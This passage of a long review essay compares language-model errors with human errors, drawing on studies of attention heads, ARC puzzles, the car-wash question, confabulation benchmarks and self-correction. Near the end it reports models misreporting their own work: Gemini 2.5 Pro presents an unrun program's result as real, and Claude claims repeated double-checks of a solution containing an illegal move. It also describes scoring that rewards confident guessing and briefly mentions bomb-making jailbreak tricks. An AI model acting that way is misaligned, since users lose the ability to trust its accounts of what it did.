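Many models made the same errors as people. The closest match was Google's Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model that got 61 percent right. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the problems into 22 groups by topic and type of question. Across these groups, the model's preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure somewhat overstates the resemblance, because it comes from the best-fitting of many models and because averaging over groups removes the noise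 of single problems. On the problems that differed by one object, the correlation was 0.40, which accounts for about 16 percent of the variation. The resemblance between models and people remained after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were.

If people made these errors because their attention lapsed, they should often get the same question right the next time. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the problems to a second group and later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. They estimated that an error the first time made another error on that question 3.84 times as likely. Participants also had to explain their answers in writing, and some defended wrong answers.

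This result complicates both readings of model failure. It undermines the assumption that people reason about everyday events with a mental model that ignores irrelevant detail. It also means that this type of human error is more like a habit than a slip. People can correct it if they step back and think, but they mostly don't. A language model that repeatedly fails the same question may therefore still be failing as people do.

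The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent. They avoided many mistakes that people made, and their answers predicted human accuracy less well. Even so, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that people more often got wrong. It seems to have found the same problems hard but kept working on them until it got them right.

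### Switching off parts of the network

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined Gemma 4 12B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, to find what made the model answer as people do. For each problem they wrote three variants with a different answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three with the same answer, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They reran the original problem, each time replacing one head's activity with its activity on a variant. They classed a head as sensitive to abstract structure if this changed the output mainly when the variant had a different relation, and as sensitive to content if it did so mainly when only the object differed.

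The model had both abstract and content-sensitive heads, so it did not lack abstract representations. But the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get right. The researchers then switched off more and more heads, up to half of the total. The model quickly stopped resembling people when it lost its content-sensitive heads, while switching off the abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern on average across 15 models.

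This is good evidence that these models err like people because they are sensitive to content. But losing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than losing the others. Those heads tend to be in the network's early layers, and everything later depends on them, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage. The experiment also intervened only on models, so the claim that people match patterns too is still an inference from their answers, though a reasonable one given how predictable those answers are.

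### Wrong rules in grid puzzles

A choice between two options shows which questions a solver gets wrong but little about how. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analysed errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver draws the answer. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most common wrong answer made the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

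LeGris and colleagues tried to write each wrong rule as a program. They began with a short program for the correct rule, had a language model propose small edits, and kept an edited version only if it reproduced the wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of the 7,402 human errors they analysed, and for 52 to 63 percent of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

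The human errors mostly came from simpler rules. On puzzles with a hand-written correct program, the programs that reproduced people's wrong answers were 19 percent shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers used the same method to reproduce right answers, the programs were only 5 percent shorter, so the method alone does not explain the difference. About a fifth of the reproduced errors fitted some but not all of the examples. In 45 percent of cases, the person had relied on the wrong feature, such as where a shape was instead of how common it was.

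The models' errors had the same characteristics. GPT-OSS-120B has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, so LeGris and colleagues could vary the effort without changing the network.

| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzles solved per attempt | How much shorter its error programs were than the controls | Errors from relying on the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |
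| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |

People solved 59.9 percent per attempt. With less reasoning, the model used cruder rules, and more of its errors fitted no recognizable category. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that seems good enough. The result fits well with the view that the failures are of degree, since the same network made fewer and less crude errors when it reasoned for longer.

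They also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the operations in the reproduced programs. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random model error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, where it was less accurate than people, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.77. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing.

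The more accurate models made more human-looking errors here, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan found more accurate models less like people. The findings are compatible because the classifiers compared wrong answers to the same puzzle, while Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions people and models got wrong. When LeGris and colleagues compared which puzzles people and models got wrong, they too found little resemblance. Success rates on the 400 puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, against 0.49 to 0.82 between one configuration and another. So these models tend to fail on different puzzles from people, but where both fail, the stronger models' wrong answers look fairly human.

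That last finding is tentative. The stronger models made fewer errors, which gave the classifiers less to learn from. The method also missed about half of all errors. Because it could shorten a program but not lengthen it, it would tend to miss errors that came from inventing an overcomplicated rule. If people and models differ mainly in the errors the method missed, the classifiers would not have detected the difference.

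### Where the errors fall

The popular view is that AI errors are strange because they could turn up anywhere. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well admit to not knowing the subject. They argue that a language model's mistakes don't cluster by topic. A model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it is equally confident when wrong. Schneier and Sanders present no measurements, and they concede that models share some quirks with people, who also change their answers when a pollster rewords a question.

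The claim that errors don't cluster is wrong for current models, and may never have been right. Mosolova and Seddah found that models were weaker on some topics, and GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in about ten of its 136 families of questions. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a corresponding figure of 87 percent on a test of legal knowledge.

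Models may give the same wrong answer only because a question has a tempting wrong option, which would attract people too, so their errors need to be compared with people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Asking three models therefore provides much less independent information than asking three people.

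The popular view is at least right that people find it hard to predict where a model will fail, partly because the questions that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on medical, English and mathematics questions whose difficulty for real students was already known. The models' estimates of that difficulty had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. The models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' even less well. Models also did little better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong themselves, which supports Schneier and Sanders's point about confidence.

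*RIDE* (2025), however, tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and found that they tended to do worse on problems that people consider harder, with a correlation of −0.52 between a problem's difficulty rating and the models' accuracy. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which models preserved much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and little of it on others. The resemblance that Studdiford and Lupyan found may therefore be limited to everyday situations, where people and models rely on similar associations, whereas on a medical exam a student may not know a fact that a model has read thousands of times.

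### Sharp cut-offs

A related claim is that models either master a skill or lack it completely, whereas people are partly good at most things. In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) collected GPT-3.5's solutions to 1,000 school mathematics problems and used software to group their sentences by meaning. Groups about adding up costs or calculating in sequence came entirely from correct solutions, while a group about combinations of pizza toppings came entirely from wrong ones. Parupudi calls this contrast "profoundly non-human-like".

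The evidence for that is very weak. The toppings group contained only 11 sentences, and each sentence counted as a failure if the solution it came from had a wrong final answer. GPT-3.5 got 15 percent of all the problems wrong, so if the 11 sentences came from two solutions, both would be wrong by chance about 2 percent of the time. With more than 170 groups, a few such cases would not be surprising. Parupudi also did not test any people, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete.

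Arithmetic seemed to provide a better example. Some observers of early models noticed that they multiplied correctly up to some number of digits and then broke down, while a person's error rate rises slowly as the numbers get longer. But the same process can produce both patterns. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes *n*² single-digit multiplications. If each goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and we ignore mistakes in adding up, the chance of a correct answer is

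P = (1 − e)^(n²)

By one estimate, people get about 1.5 percent of five-digit multiplications wrong, which implies that *e* is about 0.06 percent. The other column below is for a much less reliable solver, with a rate of 5 percent.

| Digits in each number | Correct answers, 0.06% error per step | Correct answers, 5% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 27.7% |
| 7 | 97.1% | 8.1% |
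| 9 | 95.2% | 1.6% |

The second solver seems to fail abruptly past a certain point, but it uses the same method as the first and only makes more slips, so a sharp cut-off is not enough to show a difference of kind. The comparison also doesn't show that early models used the school method. The small Qwen model that Bolton and colleagues tested got the rough size of its products right but the exact digits wrong, which suggests it used some other method.

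The comparison was also unfair, because people normally multiply long numbers on paper, while early models had to answer immediately. Few people could multiply two seven-digit numbers in their heads, so human accuracy would also fall sharply without paper, probably at fewer digits. The leading models now get nine-digit products right, so the old observation applies only to smaller or older models.

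### What shared errors can show about mechanism

Irrelevant content misleads people too, so errors of this kind cannot by themselves show that models don't reason. But similar errors do not prove a similar mechanism. The models can't have copied the mistake that stew gets warmer on a table, because nobody writes that, but they could have learned to associate stew with stoves from text, while people learn it from kitchens. Similar errors may also come from the problem itself, since any solver that stops searching early will tend to find simple rules that fit only some of the examples. The shared errors on ARC are evidence that people and models both limit their effort, but much weaker evidence that they search in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan's intervention goes further because it identifies which parts of the network produce the resemblance, but there is no equivalent experiment on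 people.

Differences are just as hard to interpret, because the resemblance has to shrink as models improve, even if nothing about their mechanism changes. Suppose one solver has an accuracy of *b* and a better one has an accuracy of *a*, and that the better one fails only on questions that the other also fails. This is as alike as their errors can be. The correlation between their patterns of right and wrong answers is then

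r = √[ (1 − a)b / (a(1 − b)) ]

If two solvers are each right 71 percent of the time, the correlation between their results can be as high as 1. If one of them is right 90 percent of the time and the other stays at 71, the maximum is 0.52, and at 99 percent it is 0.16. This effect must explain some of the lost resemblance in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, though Studdiford and Lupyan used a somewhat different measure.

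Training for correct answers probably makes models' errors less like people's, since it removes the errors they share with people along with the rest. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) makes a related argument about strategic games. People regularly depart from the theoretically best strategy, so a model that has learned to play it will be bad at predicting what they do. Such training doesn't always remove the resemblance, since Gemma 4 12B's errors resembled people's even though it had further training after learning to predict text.

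The errors that remain may be less human because models have different weaknesses. People forget, tire and run out of time, whereas models misread images and have gaps wherever their training data did. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that as models improve, their remaining errors on easy tasks become more consistent, varying less between attempts. If so, the absurd mistakes of the best models are increasingly fixed blind spots, and they resemble a distracted person's mistakes less than GPT-3's did.

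But an expert's errors also differ from a beginner's. A logician who has practised Wason's task no longer makes the usual mistake, and we don't conclude that the logician has a different kind of mind. The average online participant is the wrong standard for a model that scores 20 points higher. It would be better to compare the strongest models with skilled people who have plenty of time and paper, on problems hard enough that both still make errors, but none of these studies did that.

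## False associations and errors of memory

People who expect stew on a table to get warmer do so because one word has reminded them of another that usually goes with it. Psychologists have studied such errors mainly as errors of memory and can induce them almost at will. If models' absurd answers arise in the same way, that supports the view that their failures are of degree, because nobody concludes from a false memory that a person has no memory.

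### How human retrieval goes wrong

In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". The words on each list were all associated with one word that was missing from it, in this case "sleep". When the students wrote down the words they remembered immediately after hearing a list, they included the missing word 40 percent of the time, and 55 percent in a second experiment with an expanded set of lists. On a later recognition test they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard, and many said they specifically remembered hearing the missing words.

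In the Moses illusion, people fail to notice a false association in a question. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and about four in five answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah that people miss the error, but hardly anyone would miss it if the question named Nixon.

Retrieval can also partly fail. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words such as "sextant". Students who felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue but could not produce it still guessed its first letter correctly 57 percent of the time. Similar memories also interfere with each other. In 1957 Benton Underwood compared earlier experiments and found that people who had learned a single list of words recalled roughly three quarters of it a day later, while those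 who had already learned many similar lists recalled about a quarter.

Sotala's plan to play a video game during a power cut is another example. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he describes it as an old reaction so strongly "cached" that it briefly overrode what he knew. He thinks Claude's errors in fiction feel much the same. The comparison is only an impression, and his episode ended differently, since he caught himself before finishing the thought.

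### Similar tests on models

The word-list experiment does not transfer well to a language model, because the list is still in the model's input when it answers. Questions like the one about Moses transfer better. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models a set of these semantic illusions, along with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Larger models more often made the mistakes people make. The smallest models presumably avoided them because they lacked the knowledge to be misled, so such an error can be a sign of progress. Further training of a different kind then removed most of these errors in the ChatGPT models.

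Interference has a close counterpart in language models. Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the values of the same items, then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as earlier values accumulated, and models often answered with an outdated value. Telling them to ignore the earlier values helped little. This closely resembles Underwood's result, but a person who makes this error has lost access to the right value, whereas the right value was still in the model's input, close to the end. A fairer human comparison would let people keep the list and give them a few seconds to search it.

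The reversal curse looked like better evidence for a difference of kind. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on made-up facts stated in one direction, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models did no better than if they had never seen the fact. GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. People also find some things, such as the alphabet, easier to recall in the order they learned them. Still, a person who remembered the sentence about Hawthorne would usually remember something when asked the reverse question.

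The reversal curse never applied to facts in the prompt, which models could reverse easily. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta largely removed it for facts learned in training by also training on text with the order of words or phrases reversed. So the architecture can store a fact in both directions. But this method supplies the missing direction, so it doesn't show that a model will infer it from one mention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a survey from that year that still listed the curse among the causes of false statements. The curse is now best seen as a gap in what ordinary training teaches, and whether that makes it a difference of kind depends on what counts as the same training.

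### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash their car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. Short distances are usually associated with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that Opper, a company that provides access to many models, repeated the question, requiring each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose "drive". Over ten runs, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Models that chose "walk" gave savings in time and fuel as their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

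Ten runs per model are too few to support Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that failed every time. A model that is right one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. And in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is closely related to models on the list, answered correctly in all 100 trials when given a short instruction on how to set out its reasoning.

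Right answers need the same caution. On the single run, the answer from Perplexity's Sonar was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. On the next ten runs, the argument was the same but the answer was to walk.

Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said drive. That beats 46 of the 53 models, but more than a quarter of people still gave the absurd answer. Some of them may have tapped a button without reading, since they were answering on a platform for quick judgements. If so, half of those who didn't read would have been right by luck and half wrong, and the share who were actually misled by the distance would be smaller than 28.5 percent. Even so, this result makes it hard to maintain that nobody who understands cars could make the mistake.

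### Measuring the pull of the distance

Counting wrong answers doesn't reveal how strongly each part of the question affected them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this in seven openly available models. They put the car wash 100 metres away and, instead of letting the model write, read off the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. The score is

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

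so a positive score favours walking. They then replaced the distance or the goal and recorded how far the score moved. In the version with the largest effects, "just 100m away" became "100km away", and "get my car washed" became "buy a coffee". Dividing the average change from replacing the distance by the average change from replacing the goal gives a ratio. Someone who had understood the question would have a ratio of about zero, since changing the distance would make no difference and changing the goal would reverse the answer.

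For the six models that answered "walk", the ratio ranged from 8.7 to 38. These figures are less exact than they look, because a hundred kilometres is a thousand times the original distance and there is no obvious way to change a goal by as much. With vaguer replacements ("not far from my home" and "take care of something"), the same six models had ratios from 1.2 to 19. Li and colleagues therefore take the ratios to show only which cue mattered more.

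They put more weight on a second experiment, in which they varied the distance to the car wash and to a coffee shop in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to buy coffee makes sense if the shop is near.

| Model | Ratio, contradicting replacement | Ratio, vague replacement | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" | Coffee: first distance favouring "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
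| Qwen3-4B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 7.6 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.7 | 18.7 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.7 | 6.2 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.2 | 1.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.7 | 2.2 | 3 km | none up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The score for the car wash fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the score for coffee, only lower. If the goal had decided the answer, the score would have stayed below zero at every distance and changed little. In Qwen3-32B, the goal of washing the car typically cut the odds of "walk" by a factor of about 18, but at the distance in the original question the odds were still hundreds to one in favor of walking. The goal had an effect, but the association between short distances and walking was stronger. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because it had only a weak preference for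 walking, even when the goal was coffee.

We would expect this pattern from a false association, with a strong cue overriding a weaker but more relevant one. It does not show that people are different, because nobody varied the distance for the 10,000 people. Their answers might also have followed a curve, with more of them saying drive if the car wash was five kilometres away. The method also captures only the model's immediate preference, before any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings of the question here but was right only once in ten runs in Wunderlich's test, so small differences in wording and format evidently matter a lot.

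### How newer models answer

Newer models are divided. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll, took one answer from each model, and 22 answered "walk" while 12 answered "drive". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "drive". Claude Opus 4.7 answered "walk", though its predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered "drive". Grok 4 had correctly answered "drive" ten times out of ten in February, but answered "walk" in this poll. The question was famous by then, and Sonar Pro, which answered correctly, identified it as the "car wash test" and explained its purpose.

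Li and colleagues point out a less obvious problem with counting correct answers. A model will say drive if it has noticed that the car must come along, but also if it has merely learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To separate the two, one can ask whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. So they wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden requirement and reversed the sensible choice. Their measure is

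S = P(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it does not)

A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, even if it always makes the cautious choice, and a perfect model scores 1. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, but this is somewhat inflated because questions were also selected based on their agreement. Ten models, as they stood in July 2026, scored between 0.41 and 0.88. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement that applied, but it made the cautious choice in 18 percent of trials without a requirement. Similarly, someone who has just fallen for the question about Moses may become suspicious of the same question about Noah.

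Most of the models could therefore handle most hidden requirements. They did worst when an object has to be at the destination, as at the car wash, choosing correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said drive in only 46 percent of trials. The failure extends beyond the viral car wash question, but it is not a general inability to think about prerequisites. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score despite having said walk in Opper's poll, so the car wash question is a poor guide to how a model does on the others.

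### Whether the knowledge was there all along

A false association is a lapse only if the person or model has the right knowledge and could have used it. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) gives some evidence of such lapses in models. When its prompt made a model write down the situation and the task before answering, the model said to drive in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17 it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it had written about getting the person there. The prompt contained no new information about cars. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, placed the same instruction inside long prompts of the kind companies use in their products, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 30 percent. So the model had the knowledge, but the rest of the prompt affected whether the model used it.

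Wu, Xue and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each with numbers that invited a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. This score is weak evidence about everyday reliability, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them.

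Models often mentioned the impossibility but carried on. GLM-5.1, for example, avoided the trap in 27 percent of cases and in another 44 percent mentioned the problem but complied anyway. Sotala had suspected something similar, and compared it to research on why some tricks get a model to describe how to make a bomb. The model begins a sentence that complies, then seems to recognize that it should refuse, but finishes the sentence first.

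Wu and colleagues took cases of this sort from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Over 90 percent of the answers were correct, so the researchers conclude that misleading details suppress knowledge that models have. This is convincing for these cases but unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. They did not ask the same questions for cases in which a model had missed the problem altogether and so might really lack the knowledge. Even Opus 4.7 missed the problem altogether in 31 percent of cases.

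They also found that a general instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores substantially. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks, and the instruction may have made models more suspicious without helping them retrieve the relevant fact. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved the measure, by 0.04. The models already did well on most of those questions, so they had limited room to improve.

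### Confabulation and the reward for guessing

In the car-wash cases the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, but when it confabulates, it answers confidently without the knowledge it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns basic training on text. Suppose we use the trained model to sort statements into valid and invalid, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

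rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. This ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and basic training tends to make it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell true ones from false ones if it has never seen them, and it has to produce false ones at a high rate.

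This result extends an earlier one by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which estimates a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once is a guide to how many don't appear at all. Ecologists use a version of this old statistical method to estimate how many species they have missed.

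This applies to anything that learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text, regardless of the type of network or whether it predicts one word at a time, so it does not identify a defect peculiar to language models. A system can avoid making false statements by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be a bad model of the text.

The second part explains why later training has not taught models to admit ignorance more often. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is 25 percent sure therefore gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so developers who train for high scores are training models to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students in an exam, who also bluff when a blank earns nothing. People learn outside school that a confident mistake can be worse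 than admitting ignorance, while models, they write, are always in "test-taking" mode. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose half a point on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 percent sure.

### How much leading models differ

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses that scoring rule. The firm asks models factual questions from many fields and defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The rate therefore measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

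In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's other results that season were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. For three models, the published scores are enough to calculate the rest to within rounding error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share right when it gave a full answer | Hallucination rate |
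|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% |

Fable gave the most correct answers, and Carbon made by far the fewest errors. Carbon is preferable to Fable if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

A spread this wide is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models confabulate at some fixed, built-in rate, since all of these systems start from the same kind of training on text. The change over time is also evidence against that claim. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Within a year Google had brought the rate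 down to 11 percent and then, in a different model, to 4. The firm replaced some questions in between, but that can't account for a change of this size. Basic training does seem to build in a pressure to guess, but developers can evidently counteract most of it if they choose to.

A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, though. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, and it must have declined to answer nearly all the others. Argon's caution has a drawback too, since its net score implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

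### Knowing that one does not know

People can often tell whether they know something without recalling it. The students in Brown and McNeill's experiment could tell that they knew a word before they could say it. In 1965 Joseph Hart found that people who could not recall a fact were more likely to pick it out from several options if they felt they would recognize it. We can also tell at once that we have never known something, such as a stranger's telephone number, without going through everything we know.

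Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that it has something comparable to people's feeling of knowing. It got 93 percent of the questions it answered right. If it had declined questions at random, the ones it answered would be a fair sample of the whole test, and it would know about 93 percent of all the answers. That is hardly credible when the best score of any model was 68. So it must have declined mainly where it would have been wrong. It may be relying partly on how obscure a question looks, but people's feelings of knowing rely on such hints too.

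Research on the internal workings of models supports this. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research that found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is true. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer questions about people. The model declined by default, but parts of the network that responded to familiar names switched this default off. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, his name was familiar enough to switch the default off, but the model did not know the answer and named a famous paper he had not written. People make much the same mistake when they recognize a name and assume they know about the person.

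In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, however, models did little better than chance at predicting which exam questions they would get wrong. Foreseeing an error in a long calculation is harder than recognizing whether one has met a fact. The network may also contain information that the model cannot report. On present evidence, models have a usable sense of which facts they know, but many have had little training in acting on it, which is a difference of degree rather than of kind.

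The analogy with human memory is weaker for the sources of knowledge. A person who knows a colleague's birthday can often remember learning it at a party, and use that memory to judge whether to trust the date. Psychologists call memory of such occasions episodic memory. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections slightly with each passage of text and keeps no separate record of the occasion, so a model that is asked how it learned something has to construct an answer, and may make up a source as readily as it makes up a birthday. Human episodic memory can also be wrong, as the students who remembered hearing "sleep" show. But it usually gives people a second way to check a fact, and models seem to have no equivalent for what they learned in training.

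Within a conversation, models have the advantage over people. A model that has looked up a page has the exact text in its input and can quote it, which few people could do an hour after reading it. Developers can therefore work around the missing record by letting models search and keep notes, although its absence is a real structural difference.

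## Noticing and correcting one's own errors

A person who says "I swimmed yesterday" and immediately corrects it to "swam" has made a slip, and the correction shows that they knew the right form. Likewise, if a model can catch its own error, it probably had the ability and misapplied it, while an error it misses every time it checks suggests that it lacks the ability.

Missing an error doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, since writers can reread a page several times without noticing that a word they know well is missing. Nor does catching an error prove that the model can do the task, because checking is often easier than doing. A model that spots an illegal move in a puzzle has shown that it knows the rules, but not that it could find the solution.

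It also matters who or what notices the error. When a user points it out, the model may agree only because it tends to defer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models became less accurate when users merely challenged their answers, so they must have abandoned more right answers than they repaired wrong ones. An outside test, such as running a program, also detects the error for the model, but the model can't pass it just by admitting a mistake. Models have done worst at correcting errors without any outside help, which is the best evidence that a model has an ability and misapplied it.

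### The sliding puzzle

The sliding puzzle in Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* involved all these kinds of correction. Its board has nine squares, six holding named tiles and three empty, and a tile can slide up, down or sideways into an empty square.

| Tile | Start | Target | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | top left | centre | 2 |
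| Leaf | top middle | bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | middle left | bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | centre | top left | 2 |
| Star | middle right | top middle | 2 |
| Flower | bottom middle | top right | 3 |

These distances add up to 15, so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves, and solutions of that length exist.

Claude 3.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had "double-checked" its solution several times. But its seventh move sent Snake left, into a square that Flower occupied, and listed Snake's current square as the destination. When Sotala asked what was going on in move 7, Claude reviewed the move and noticed the wrong destination but not that Flower was in the way. Its "corrected" version still moved Snake left, this time replacing Flower, so little had changed except the description. Claude admitted the error once Sotala explained it.

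Other models did no better. Grok 3 agreed that one of its moves was illegal but did not attempt a new solution. GPT-4.5 said that after careful consideration the minimum was 30 moves, but no legal solution can have that length. Each move takes one tile a square closer to its target or a square further away, so reducing the total distance from 15 to zero takes an odd number of moves.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, distinguishes the performance of reconsidering from correction based on something concrete, such as a tool's result or a retrieved fact. A model can learn to write that it has checked its work without learning to check it, and Claude's double-checks look like this kind of performance.

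Yet Claude could solve the puzzle with a program if Sotala first asked it for a general method. OpenAI's o3 later wrote such a program without the hint. It used a breadth-first search, which tries every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, so the first solution it finds takes the fewest possible moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same method but did not run it, and reported a result of 23 moves as if it had.

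The success of o3 shows that it could leave tracking the tiles to a more reliable program, as people do with pencil and paper. Because a program that allows only legal moves cannot make Claude's error, this success does not show that models had become better at noticing illegal moves.

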